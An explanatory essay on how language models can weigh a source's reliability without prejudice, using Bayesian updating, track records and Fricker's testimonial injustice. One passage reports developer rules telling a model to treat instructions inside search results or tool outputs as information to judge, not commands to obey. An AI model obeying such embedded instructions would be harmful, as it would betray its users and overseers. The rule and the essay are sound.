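# Source credibility and prejudice in the judgments of language models

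## What is the difference between weighing a source and being prejudiced against it?

Large language models (*models* from here on) are the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They read large amounts of text written by people and other machines, and users ask them to assess it. Most of this text is attributed to a source, such as a newspaper, a ministry, a professor, a stranger on a forum or another AI system. Taking the source into account can be sound reasoning, since some sources are right far more often than others. It can also be prejudice, when the judge trusts a claim more or less because of who the speaker is. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied both in people, and researchers now look for both in models.

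Suppose a model reads that one in 200 people who take a new blood-pressure drug develops liver damage, and has to judge whether the figure is right. The drug and the figure are invented for this example. The claim is worded identically in three versions, but one attributes it to the national drug regulator, another to an anonymous social media account, and the third to "a Romanian man". Which differences in the model's judgment between these versions would be justified?

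More confidence in the regulator's version is surely justified. Regulators see the trial results that companies have to submit, they collect reports of side effects from doctors, and a wrong figure would embarrass them in public. In probability theory, how much more confidence is justified depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it is false.

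The anonymous account is harder to judge. The model has almost no information about it, but that doesn't make the figure less likely to be true than it seemed before anyone posted it. Lowering that probability would require evidence, which may exist, that accounts of this kind post false figures about drugs more readily than true ones.

The Romanian man's nationality has no obvious bearing on whether he can quote a side-effect rate correctly. If the model's confidence drops when "Swiss" becomes "Romanian", something has probably gone wrong. But if the drug were sold only in Romania, a Romanian would be more likely than a Swiss person to have read the leaflet, so the man's nationality would be slight evidence of his access to the facts.

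### Where models meet attributed claims

Web search is the most familiar setting in which a language model has to judge sources. Older systems that fetched documents for a model usually drew on small, vetted databases, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) recounts, whereas current assistants browse the open web and write reports from large numbers of pages. Somebody has already decided which sources in a vetted database deserve trust, but on the open web the model has to decide, often between pages that contradict one another. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) calls models in this position epistemic intermediaries, meaning that they stand between the evidence and a person who will act on it, in medicine or finance for example. The paper also separates this problem from sycophancy, the habit of deferring to the user's opinions. Here the influence comes from the documents the model reads,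 whatever the user prefers.

Fact-checking raises the same issue more directly, because a politician's statement usually reaches the checker with the politician's name attached. Teachers and companies also use models to mark essays, screen job applications and review papers or code, and unless someone removes the names, the model sees whose work it is judging.

A model that coordinates other AI systems also has to decide which of their reports to believe. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should behave, puts such reports in the same class as search results and shared documents. Claude should treat them as information to judge, and should not obey instructions in them. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. OpenAI's Model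 Spec (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, likewise tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources. Both developers want models to consider the source, so a model that gave every website equal weight would be breaking their rules.

A claim can be attributed to the wrong source. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages presented as coming from Anthropic, and the same caution applies to the regulator's figure if the model found it on a page that only mentions the regulator. Whether the regulator published the figure is a separate question from whether the figure is right.

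When the source is an AI system, readers may have little to judge it by. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers can trace a human claim to whoever first made it and on what authority, ask what the speaker stands to gain, and check the speaker's track record, but that they can't do these things with a language model's answer. The argument goes too far on track records, since anyone can count how many of a model's past answers in a field were right, although that count won't show where a new answer came from.

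### Testimony, argument and graded work

How much a source's name should matter depends on what the judge has to do with the claim. In philosophy, *testimony* is any case of learning something from somebody's say-so. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a seashell in a pocket. If I show you the seashell, you believe in it because you have seen it, but if I only tell you about it, you believe in it because I said so, and by asserting it I have committed myself to giving you genuine information. The side-effect figure in the opening example is testimony in this sense, because the sentence alone gives the judge no evidence to check.

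Speakers make mistakes and sometimes lie, so hearers have to decide when someone's word alone is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) treats this as the dominant problem of the field. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent support for accepting testimony, from perception or inference. Their opponents, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, hold that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. The dispute hardly matters for the regulator, because there is plenty of evidence that it is reliable, but it does matter for the anonymous account. A reductionist wants some sign that such accounts are reliable before accepting the figure, while a follower of Reid trusts the account at first and looks for reasons not to.

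An *argument* gives the reader reasons they can check. Suppose the anonymous account posts the table of results from the drug trial and divides the cases of liver damage by the number of patients. The reader can redo the division, so it doesn't matter who did it first. Sperber and colleagues quote the philosopher Paul Grice, who calls the speaker U: "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work". Most real arguments also depend partly on trust, however. In this one, the reader can check the division but has to take somebody's word that the table is genuine.

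*Graded work* is different because the judge is assessing the work rather than trying to learn a fact from its author. A teacher who marks a proof of Pythagoras' theorem already knows that the theorem is true. In OpenAI's example, two users submit identical proofs of this theorem under the names Mike and Maria. The model should give both the same score, and giving Maria half a point less counts as a violation.

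The lower mark would be unjustified even if the teacher were right about the student. If Maria failed her last three tests, that record is a fair basis for predicting her next result, but her mark should depend only on this proof, which the teacher can read in full. Scientific reviewing falls between these cases, because a reviewer can check a paper's reasoning as a teacher checks a proof but usually has to trust the authors' report that they ran the experiment.

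### Vigilance toward the source and toward the content

Sperber and colleagues proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which means guarding against misinformation from others. Vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. People walk through a crowd without fear of collision partly because they all pay some attention to one another. Similarly, a listener can believe most of what others say while staying alert.

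Vigilance toward the source means judging whom to believe. A good informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both vary with the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this finely takes effort, so hearers often settle for a general impression of trustworthiness, which social stereotypes influence. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that hearers need stereotypes as shortcuts when they judge a speaker on the spot, and that a shortcut may be entirely proper or may mislead, depending on the stereotype.

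Vigilance toward the content means judging a claim by what it says, whoever makes it. A logical proof is believable and a contradiction unbelievable whatever the source. Most claims are less clear-cut, and a hearer tests them against existing beliefs. When a claim conflicts with those beliefs, the hearer must either doubt the claim or revise the beliefs. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, you dismiss the report. If you thought Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you that he is 29, you correct yourself. If a friend you trust gives Gil an age that you find hard to believe, you must lower your confidence either in the friend or in your own eyes. So a hearer can reasonably lose trust in a source because of what the source has just said, without being prejudiced against it.

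Pradhan and Goley apply the distinction to language models, separating attention to who is speaking from attention to whether a report is internally consistent. The distinction also helps explain why names matter so much in some tasks. Drawing on research about reading, *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* notes that people rely on the source when they cannot evaluate the content themselves. The model is in a similar position with the drug figure. One in two hundred and one in two thousand both sound possible, so without the trial data the model has to rely mostly on the name.

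### Reliability, credibility and the effect of a name

The *source* of a claim is the person, institution or system to which someone attributes it. A source's *reliability* in a given field is how well its assertions separate true claims from false ones. A source can be right most of the time without being reliable. For example, a website that called every drug on the market safe would be right about most of them, but it would be useless as a guide because it would also call the dangerous ones safe.

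*Credibility* is how reliable a judge takes a source to be, rightly or wrongly. Two models can give the same regulator different credibility, even though its actual reliability is the same in both cases.

A *track record* is a source's past assertions in a field, checked against what proved true. It is the most direct evidence of reliability, though a short record is weak evidence, and a good record on drug safety is little evidence of reliability on economics. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) make a similar distinction in *What Counts as Evidence?*, where their tests of models separate "source history", meaning how often a source's earlier reports matched later verification, from the source's identity. They also warn that several speakers who agree may all be repeating one original report, in which case their agreement adds less than it seems to.

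*Source sensitivity* is any change in a model's judgment caused by changing the stated source while keeping the content fixed. The term is neutral, so it applies both if the model trusts the drug figure more from the regulator than from the anonymous account and if it is less confident when the source is the Romanian man rather than the Swiss man.

*Earned sensitivity* is the part of this change that the sources' track records justify. If the regulator has been right about side effects far more often than the account, it deserves much more weight, and a model that weighs the two equally is making a mistake. The *identity effect* is the part that remains when two sources have the same track record. If the Swiss man and the Romanian man have identical histories of correct and incorrect statements about drugs, any remaining difference in the model's judgment is an identity effect.

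### A working definition of prejudice

Fricker thinks a hearer has a clear duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. We can start by treating prejudice as one way of failing in this duty. *A judgment of credibility is prejudiced if the evidence about the source's reliability does not support it, or if it resists such evidence.* Philosophers have richer theories, some of which require an ethical fault in the hearer, but an experimenter can apply this definition to a model without first settling whether models have motives.

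The model has no support for trusting the Romanian man less because he is Romanian. It would also be resisting evidence if it saw a long list of drug figures he had quoted correctly, longer and better than the Swiss man's, and still trusted him less. Even a low opinion that happened to be accurate would be suspect if no amount of evidence could have changed it.

Prejudice can also raise credibility. Fricker calls too little credibility a *deficit* and too much an *excess*, and notes that an accent alone can cause either. She sees injustice mainly in deficits, since being overrated rarely wrongs anyone, but an excess is just as bad for accuracy. In one of her examples, a professor gives a draft to an admiring junior colleague and gets gentler comments than the draft needed. A model could be too gentle in the same way when it reviews papers with famous names on them.

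A person can misjudge a source without being prejudiced against it. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up an acquaintance on the web, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on a technical question in ethics. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. She underrated him because of the evidence she had, and nothing suggests that she would persist once she learned the truth. A language model might misjudge a newspaper just as innocently if its training data describe the newspaper as it was ten years ago. We can test this by showing the model the newspaper's recent record and seeing whether its judgment changes.

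Some identity effects are not prejudice. Joan, a dealer in Japanese prints, may have the same track record as another dealer, but a buyer would still be sensible to discount her word when she is selling. An identity effect can be measured, but calling it prejudice also requires ruling out differences, such as a conflict of interest, that bear on whether the source is telling the truth this time.

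### One change of judgment, two explanations

Suppose the model accepts the drug figure when it comes from the regulator but doubts it when it comes from the Romanian man. Its training data may have contained good evidence that regulators report such figures correctly and that private individuals often misreport them, or it may trust Romanians less because they are Romanian. Either cause, or a mixture of the two, would produce the same pair of answers, so we can't identify the cause from the answers alone.

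Replacing the regulator with a Swiss man makes the comparison fairer, because both sources are now private individuals. It is still inconclusive, because the drug may be on sale in only one of the two countries. Better-known sources are even harder to compare fairly. A model may have read thousands of documents about one newspaper and a handful about another, so changing the name also changes what the model knows about the source. To isolate the identity effect, the experimenter needs sources with equal records and must show the model those records.

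An unchanged answer is no easier to interpret. The model may have missed the difference between the sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that it may also have identified the difference but not used it, or used it but given more weight to something else, such as the order of the reports. Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a Romanian pharmacist has an excellent record on side effects and a Swiss pharmacist has a mediocre one. On their records, a model should trust the Romanian much more. If it trusts them equally, a prejudice about nationality may have cancelled the effect of the records, even though the model looks even-handed.

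## How much should a source's reliability change a belief?

How much a source's assertion should change a judge's belief depends on how often the source asserts true claims and how often it asserts false ones. Suppose a medical bulletin prints 80% of the true claims about drugs that reach its editors and 20% of the false ones. It prints a claim that the judge had thought 30% likely to be true. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 300 are true, and the bulletin prints 240 of them. It also prints 140 of the 700 false ones. Of the 380 printed claims, 240 are true, so the judge's confidence should rise from 30% to about 63%.

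Suppose the judge had instead found the claim on a health blog that repeats 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Out of the same 1,000 claims, the blog repeats 285 true ones and 560 false ones, so confidence should rise only to about 34%. The blog misses fewer true claims than the bulletin does, but it would probably have repeated the claim even if it were false.

### Bayes' rule for testimony

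Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply to arguments from more and less reliable sources. Write H for "the claim is true" and A for "the source asserts it". Then:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A)

P(not H | A) = P(A | not H) × P(not H) / P(A)

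Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(A), the overall probability that the source makes the assertion, which is usually hard to estimate:

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the source's report. The right side is the odds before the report, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The bulletin's likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 12 to 7, a 63% chance. The blog's ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19.

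Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The bulletin's assertion then adds 1.39 to the log-odds of the claim (in natural logarithms) and the blog's adds 0.17, whatever the judge believed before. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the prior belief. The bulletin raises a belief of 30% by 33 points, a belief of 1% by only three, and a belief of 95% by less than four. Anyone who measures how far a source's name moves a language model's confidence should therefore compare log-odds, because in percentage points the same trust in a source will look large on one claim and tiny on another.

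A source's omission of a claim is also evidence, if the source considered the claim and left it out. The bulletin omits 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones, while the blog omits 5% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Each is four times as likely to omit a false claim as a true one, so an omission by either should lower a 30% belief to about 10%. The blog's omissions are therefore as informative as the bulletin's, even though its assertions are nearly worthless as evidence.

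A useful track record has to include false claims that the source had the chance to repeat. In a field where 95% of claims are true, 96% of the blog's statements would be true even though its likelihood ratio would still be 1.19.

Often a judge isn't sure whether the source describing some evidence is reliable. Hahn and colleagues handle this by averaging over the two possibilities. Suppose the source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would give the same report half the time whether or not the claim is true. Suppose also that the evidence, if genuine, would prove the claim. The source then gives this report with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% if the claim is true, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% if it is false. So the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 4, however strong the evidence sounds, and a judge who started at 50% should move to 80%.

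Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine source and evidence in roughly this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues, including one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students thought Jimmy should be more convinced by fifty experiments and by *Science*, and their ratings were especially high when the fifty experiments were reported in *Science*. In another experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their own belief in an energy drink before and after reading a message about it. The message was clearly more convincing from a consumer watchdog than from a spam email only when it was of middling strength. Both patterns fit Bayes' rule, but the experiments were not a strict test of it, since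 the rule allows a better source to widen or narrow the effect of better evidence, depending on how convinced people already are.

### Questions with several possible answers

Suppose a question has K possible answers. The source picks the right one with probability r, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other K − 1. If the answer it names is right, it had probability r of naming it. If some other answer is right, the probability that it would make this particular mistake is only (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the log-odds shift:

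log-odds shift = log( (K − 1)r / (1 − r) )

The shift is zero when the source's reliability r equals the chance rate 1/K, positive when r is above it, and negative when r is below it. A source that is right 40% of the time does worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, so its "yes" should slightly lower the judge's probability of "yes". On questions with four options, 40% is well above the chance rate of 25%, and the source's answer should double the judge's odds on that option.

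*How does explicit reliability guide choices?* describes an experiment in which people saw six red or blue squares, each labelled with the probability that its source was correct, and had to decide which colour was right. A source labelled 50% should not affect the decision. A source labelled 30% that shows red supports blue as strongly as a source labelled 70% that shows blue.

The mathematician Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), posed two problems that show why the number of possible mistakes matters. In one, somebody draws a ticket from an urn of n numbered tickets and a witness announces the number. In the other, the urn holds one white ball and n − 1 black ones, and the witness announces that the ball drawn is white. If n is 1,000 and the witness is right 90% of the time, ticket 417 and the white ball each have a probability of one in a thousand before the witness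 speaks. After the witness announces "417", that ticket has a probability of 90%, but after the witness announces "white", the white ball has a probability of only about 0.9%. This is because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong tickets and was unlikely to name 417, whereas a witness who is mistaken about a black ball always says "white".

The formula fails when a source's mistakes cluster. If a source is right on 70% of four-option questions, its choice of an answer normally multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 7. If all its mistakes fall on one tempting wrong answer, its choice of that answer multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

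### Combining a track record with a group average

A judge rarely knows r exactly and has to estimate it from a limited record, and perhaps from what is known about similar sources. Suppose graduates of one pharmacy college answer 60% of yes-or-no questions about doses correctly on average, while graduates of another answer 80% correctly. Ines went to the weaker college and Karl to the stronger one, and each has answered 45 of 50 questions correctly.

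Suppose the judge gives each college's average as much weight as ten observed answers. Ines then starts with six right out of ten and Karl with eight. Adding their own records gives Ines 51 out of 60, or 85.0%, and Karl 53 out of 60, or 88.3%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3.3.

This isn't an arbitrary way to mix the numbers. Let x be a person's true, unknown reliability. The judge can describe what is known of the group with a beta distribution, which gives each possible x a weight proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1) and has the average a/(a + b). It is the usual choice for repeated right-or-wrong results, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note. A record of k right answers out of n has a probability proportional to x^k × (1 − x)^(n−k). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution,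 with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Write g for the group average and m for a + b, the number of cases the average is worth. The new estimate is:

(mg + k) / (m + n)

The record adds the same amount to both estimates if two people share it. Subtracting one from the other therefore leaves only the group terms:

remaining gap = original gap × m / (m + n)

For Ines and Karl, the gap is 20 × 10/60, or 3.3 points. It would be 10 points after ten answers each, and one point after 190 each.

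The right value of m depends on how much members of the group differ. For a beta distribution, the variance of reliability within the group is g(1 − g)/(m + 1). If m is 10 and the average is 60%, the standard deviation is about 15 points, so the weaker college still produces many excellent pharmacists. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the average should count as much as 95 cases, and a judge who gave both colleges this weight would still have a gap of about 13 points after 50 answers. Somebody who exaggerates how alike the members of a group are will rely on the average for too long, and so will resist the evidence in the sense used in the working definition of prejudice.

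The remaining 3.3-point gap is an identity effect, because Ines and Karl have the same track record. A judge with accurate figures for both colleges would make no statistical mistake by keeping the gap, but there are moral objections to doing so that arithmetic cannot settle. The gap is not negligible in practice. If the judge had put a claim at 30%, that probability should rise to 71% if Ines vouches for it and 76% if Karl does. On the college averages alone, the figures would have been 39% and 63%.

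### What a checkable argument makes irrelevant

If you look out of the window and see rain, this morning's forecast gives you no more evidence about whether it is raining. In probability theory, the view from the window *screens off* the forecast. Evidence E screens off a source's statement S from a hypothesis H if P(H | E, S) = P(H | E).

The same can happen with arguments and their authors. Suppose a toxicologist and a first-year student have both read the results of a trial of a drug's safety. Favourable results would turn up 90% of the time if the drug is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. The toxicologist endorses the drug 95% of the time when the results are favourable and 10% when they aren't. The student often misreads the tables, and endorses it 60% of the time when the results are favourable and 40% when they aren't.

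A reader who gives the drug a 30% chance of being safe and can't see the results should raise this to 58% if the toxicologist endorses it and to 36% if the student does. If the reader then sees that the results are favourable, the probability becomes 66% in both cases, because each endorsement depends only on the results. When the results are favourable, the toxicologist is 95% likely to endorse the drug whether or not it is safe, so the 95% cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

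Authority and argument are therefore not interchangeable. The results can still inform a reader who has heard the toxicologist's opinion, but a reader learns nothing more from the toxicologist's agreement after reading and understanding the results.

Real readers seldom reach that point. They have to trust that the results are genuine, and they may lack the training to see a flaw that the toxicologist would have noticed. In that case, the toxicologist's agreement is additional evidence that the reasoning is sound.

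Omissions are harder to see than errors. Suppose a company runs twenty trials of a useless drug, each with a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 64%, and the company can publish only that one. A reader who finds every calculation correct still needs to know whether the company publishes its failures. An expert with no stake in the result is more likely to know of contrary evidence and to mention it, which is a good reason to trust such an expert a little more even when the arguments are identical.

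### When an attack on the speaker is fair

A lawyer can reasonably point out that a witness was drunk, even though logic textbooks list the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim, as a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues cite the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton for the broader point that arguments with the form of a known fallacy can be perfectly reasonable. "This drug is safe because fifty studies found no side effects" is quite persuasive, though it has the same form as the silly argument "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't." Hahn and colleagues conclude that such arguments have to be judged by their content, through the probabilities it implies, and they credit Kevin Korb with extending this treatment to ad hominem arguments.

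When someone attacks a speaker, the judge should ask whether the fact about the speaker changes the likelihood ratio, given everything the judge can already check. A witness being drunk changes it, because drunk witnesses are more likely to report things that didn't happen, but a witness being divorced doesn't. Even a fact that bears on reliability can be screened off by evidence the judge can check directly. If a convicted fraudster posts a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, the conviction is irrelevant to anyone who can follow the proof. But if the same person posts a table of trial results, the conviction is a good reason to ask where the table came from.

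Even a fair attack on a source's credibility usually proves less than the critic would like. Suppose a critic shows that a drug's defender is paid by the manufacturer and would call the drug safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% if it weren't. The defender's word is now no stronger as evidence than the health blog's, and belief in the drug's safety should fall back almost to where it stood before the defender spoke, but not below that point. To justify a lower belief, the critic would have to show that the defender is more likely to praise unsafe drugs than safe ones.

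### Copied reports do not count twice

If two bulletins with the same record each check the claim independently and then print it, the judge can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two ratios of 4 give a combined ratio of 16, which raises a 30% belief to 87%. A third such bulletin would raise it to 96%.

Now suppose the other bulletin reprints whatever the original one prints. Once the original has printed the claim, the other will carry it whether it is true or false. The reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief should stay at 63% however many such copies appear.

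Most cases lie between pure copying and full independence. Suppose the other bulletin copies the original half the time and checks for itself the other half. Once the original has printed the claim, the other prints it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% if it is false. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises belief from 63% to 72%. A judge who treated the two bulletins as independent would raise it to 87%.

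Copies are even weaker evidence when copyists make mistakes and the original is lost. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, compared the effect to looking at an object through several panes of glass, and complained that historians had given it too little attention. Suppose five people pass on a yes-or-no message and each has a 10% chance of reversing it. The last person's report matches the original fact only 66% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 for a single such witness to about 2 for the chain of five.

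### Learning about the source from the claim

Someone who hears a surprising claim can reasonably trust its source somewhat less, as with the friend's report of Gil's age, and still find the claim a little more believable than before. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance say online that they do.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out how much a source's report should change belief in the claim and trust in the source. Merdes and colleagues set out the two simplifying assumptions behind this work. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source is a *randomiser*, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

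Let h be the judge's belief in the claim before hearing it and t the probability that the source is reliable. There are two ways in which the assertion can come about. The source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability ht, or the source is unreliable and happened to assert it, which has probability (1 − t)a. Trust after the assertion is the reliable share of the total:

new trust = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

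This is lower than t whenever h is smaller than a. In words, trust should fall when the claim was less likely to be true than an unreliable source would be to assert it. Belief in the claim becomes:

new belief = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

With t at 60% and a at 50%, the source asserts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, just like the bulletin. The same assertion then has these effects on judges with different starting beliefs:

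| Belief before | Belief after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 60% | 13% |
| 30% | 63% | 60% | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 60% | 73% |

An improbable claim does not always count against its source. Ticket 417 had a one in a thousand chance of winning the lottery (h), but a witness picking numbers at random would also have had a one in a thousand chance of naming it (a). Because h equals a, the report does not change how much the witness should be trusted. The claim that vaccines cause autism does lower trust in its source, because it is improbable and unreliable people often make it.

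There is some evidence that people reason in this direction. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people trusted a source more after it made a claim they expected. Unexpected claims reduced trust in one experiment, but a similar experiment was inconclusive. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch compared independent sources with sources that shared a background, and reported support for Bovens and Hartmann's account.

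Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. Lobbyists and propagandists, for example, are unreliable because they are biased in a particular direction. The philosopher Erik Olsson's alternative model lets reliability vary continuously from always wrong, through chance, to always right. It can therefore represent a habitual liar, whose assertions are evidence for the opposite. This makes the model more realistic, but also more dangerous when the judge using it has false beliefs about the world.

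### How a mistaken judge learns to distrust accurate sources

Suppose a judge expects a source to be right two times out of three, but holds several firm, false beliefs. The source makes two true statements on different subjects, each of which the judge considers only 5% likely. By Olsson's rule, with a beta distribution for the starting trust, the judge's estimate of the source's reliability falls from 67% to 52% after the first statement and to 42%, which is worse than chance, after the second. When the source makes a third such statement, the judge's belief in it drops from 5% to under 4%.

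The judge calculated correctly. If somebody had shown the judge that the two earlier statements were true, the same starting trust would have risen to 80%. The harm came from using the judge's own opinions to decide whether those statements were true.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call this *expectation-based* updating of trust, and contrast it with an *outcome-based* strategy, in which the judge compares past statements with what happened. Manufacturers assess pregnancy tests by outcomes, since it soon becomes clear who was pregnant. Their earlier paper, *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), examines the effects of misjudging evidence. A judge who gets the strength of the evidence wrong can still reach the truth if there are many independent reports and the judge knows whether each one supports the claim or counts against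 it. But if the judge mistakes an accurate source for a liar, they will treat its reports as evidence against the truth, so more reports will lead them further astray.

Simulations suggest that expectation-based trust often brings little benefit, even to judges who start out neutral. Merdes and colleagues gave simulated judges ten reports about a yes-or-no claim. The judges began with a 50% belief in the claim and estimated the source's reliability at about two-thirds. Those who revised their trust after each report ended up about as accurate as those who never did. Neither group recognised a source that was usually wrong, because judges who start by trusting such a source come to believe its reports and then find that the reports agree with one another. Accurate background knowledge helped judges deal with bad sources. But when their expectations were very strong and the source was very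 good, Olsson's method did worse than fixed trust, because the judges gave almost no weight to the source's reports.

Part of the trouble in these simulations is that the judges store one figure for the claim and another for the source, and treat them as unrelated when the next report arrives. The two are linked, since the source is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. Suppose the source in the table asserts the 30% claim twice, and that an unreliable source tosses a coin for each report. Considering both reports together raises the claim's probability to 75%, while updating the two figures after each report raises it to 83%. Merdes and colleagues point out that this shortcut also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive. Avoiding it would mean remembering every report and recalculating from the start, which they consider unrealistic for people.

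When judges talk to one another, these errors can split them into opposing camps. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 judges who all wanted only to be accurate, and counted how often a group ended with at least one member virtually certain of the claim and another virtually certain of its opposite. When judges worked alone, some groups split this way, but only if their members revised their trust. Splits were more common when judges communicated, and more common still in larger networks. Judges who communicated also treated one another's reports as independent, so they counted repeated information as new evidence. This alone divided some groups whose members never revised their trust.

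Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, describe how a split between two camps can last. Each camp comes to see the other as reliably wrong, so the other camp's reports strengthen its own view. This can happen even if everyone only wants the truth. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that Bayesian judges' beliefs can diverge even if their opinions about the claim don't affect how they treat the evidence, provided that they started with different views of their sources.

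Checking outcomes would prevent much of this, but outcomes are not always known. A court usually hears a witness about one event, and may never learn for certain what happened. It can assume the witness is moderately reliable, or judge the witness partly by how plausible the story is. According to *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), relying on plausibility can work better than assuming a fixed reliability when the judge's background knowledge is accurate enough, but it fails systematically under less favourable conditions.

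## When does using a speaker's group become prejudice?

A judge who knows only a speaker's group can still roughly estimate the speaker's reliability. The figures for Ines and Karl, the pharmacists from a weaker and a stronger college, showed how this estimate should give way to their own records. In practice, judgments that start from a group go wrong in several ways.

The generalisation about the group may be false. If the foreign-trained doctors at a hospital misread X-rays no more often than their colleagues do, a patient who thinks otherwise will doubt sound diagnoses.

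A generalization about a speaker's group may be true but irrelevant to the speaker's claim. Footballers probably know less than nurses about treating wounds, but that is no reason to doubt a footballer's account of a car crash he saw.

Double counting is easier to miss. Suppose the hospital gives each pharmacist a reliability score that already combines her own results with her college's average, and Ines scores 85%. A manager who takes off a few more points because of her college has counted the college twice.

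Some people also refuse to consider the individual's record. If Ines answers 200 questions in a row correctly and the manager still trusts her no more than any other graduate of her college, he is ignoring far better evidence than the college's average.

A judgment based on accurate statistics about a group may still be unfair to the person judged. A shop guard might doubt a teenager who says he has paid, because teenagers steal from that shop more often than adults do. If the boy has paid, he has some reason to feel wronged. Philosophers disagree about whether the guard has also made a mistake in reasoning.

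### Testimonial injustice

Fricker calls the moral wrong in such cases *testimonial injustice*. In the central case, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class. Fricker defines this kind of prejudice as a widely held, disparaging association between a group and some attribute, one that resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment" (quoted in Davis 2016, *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*). That is, people hold on to the generalisation because of how they feel about the group.

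Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, is charged with raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker thinks it important that the jurors actually believe he is guilty, rather than privately believing him and convicting him out of cynicism. When he says that he helped the girl because he felt sorry for her, their prejudice makes them take his sympathy as presumption and trust him less.

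A stereotype can have this effect even on people who reject it. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, a father dismisses a woman's correct suspicion of murder as "female intuition". Fricker argues that the remark could silence her even if she knew the stereotype was distorted. So asking judges whether they believe a stereotype is a poor test of whether it affects them, and this is presumably true of language models too.

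Fricker's theory requires a moral fault in the hearer. If the philosopher who mistook an ethicist for a medic had done so because of a careless web search, Fricker would blame her for sloppiness but would not call the result an injustice. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it makes the theory awkward to apply to language models. A model may have no feelings about Romanians, but when it discounts a Romanian's true statements, the speaker is no better off than if it were prejudiced.

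### Can too much credibility be an injustice?

Fricker gives two reasons for thinking that giving a speaker too much credibility is not usually an injustice. Credibility, unlike money, is not generally in short supply, so giving one speaker more of it need not leave less for anyone else. Overrating a person also does not insult them as someone who knows things. She allows one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood and who has become too arrogant to learn. Even then, she thinks the accumulated flattery wrongs him, but no single act of it does.

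The philosopher José Medina disputes the point about supply. According to Luzzi, Medina describes cases in which an excess of credibility for one group accompanies a deficit for another. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) also argues that credibility can be finite, so both deficits and excesses can wrong people.

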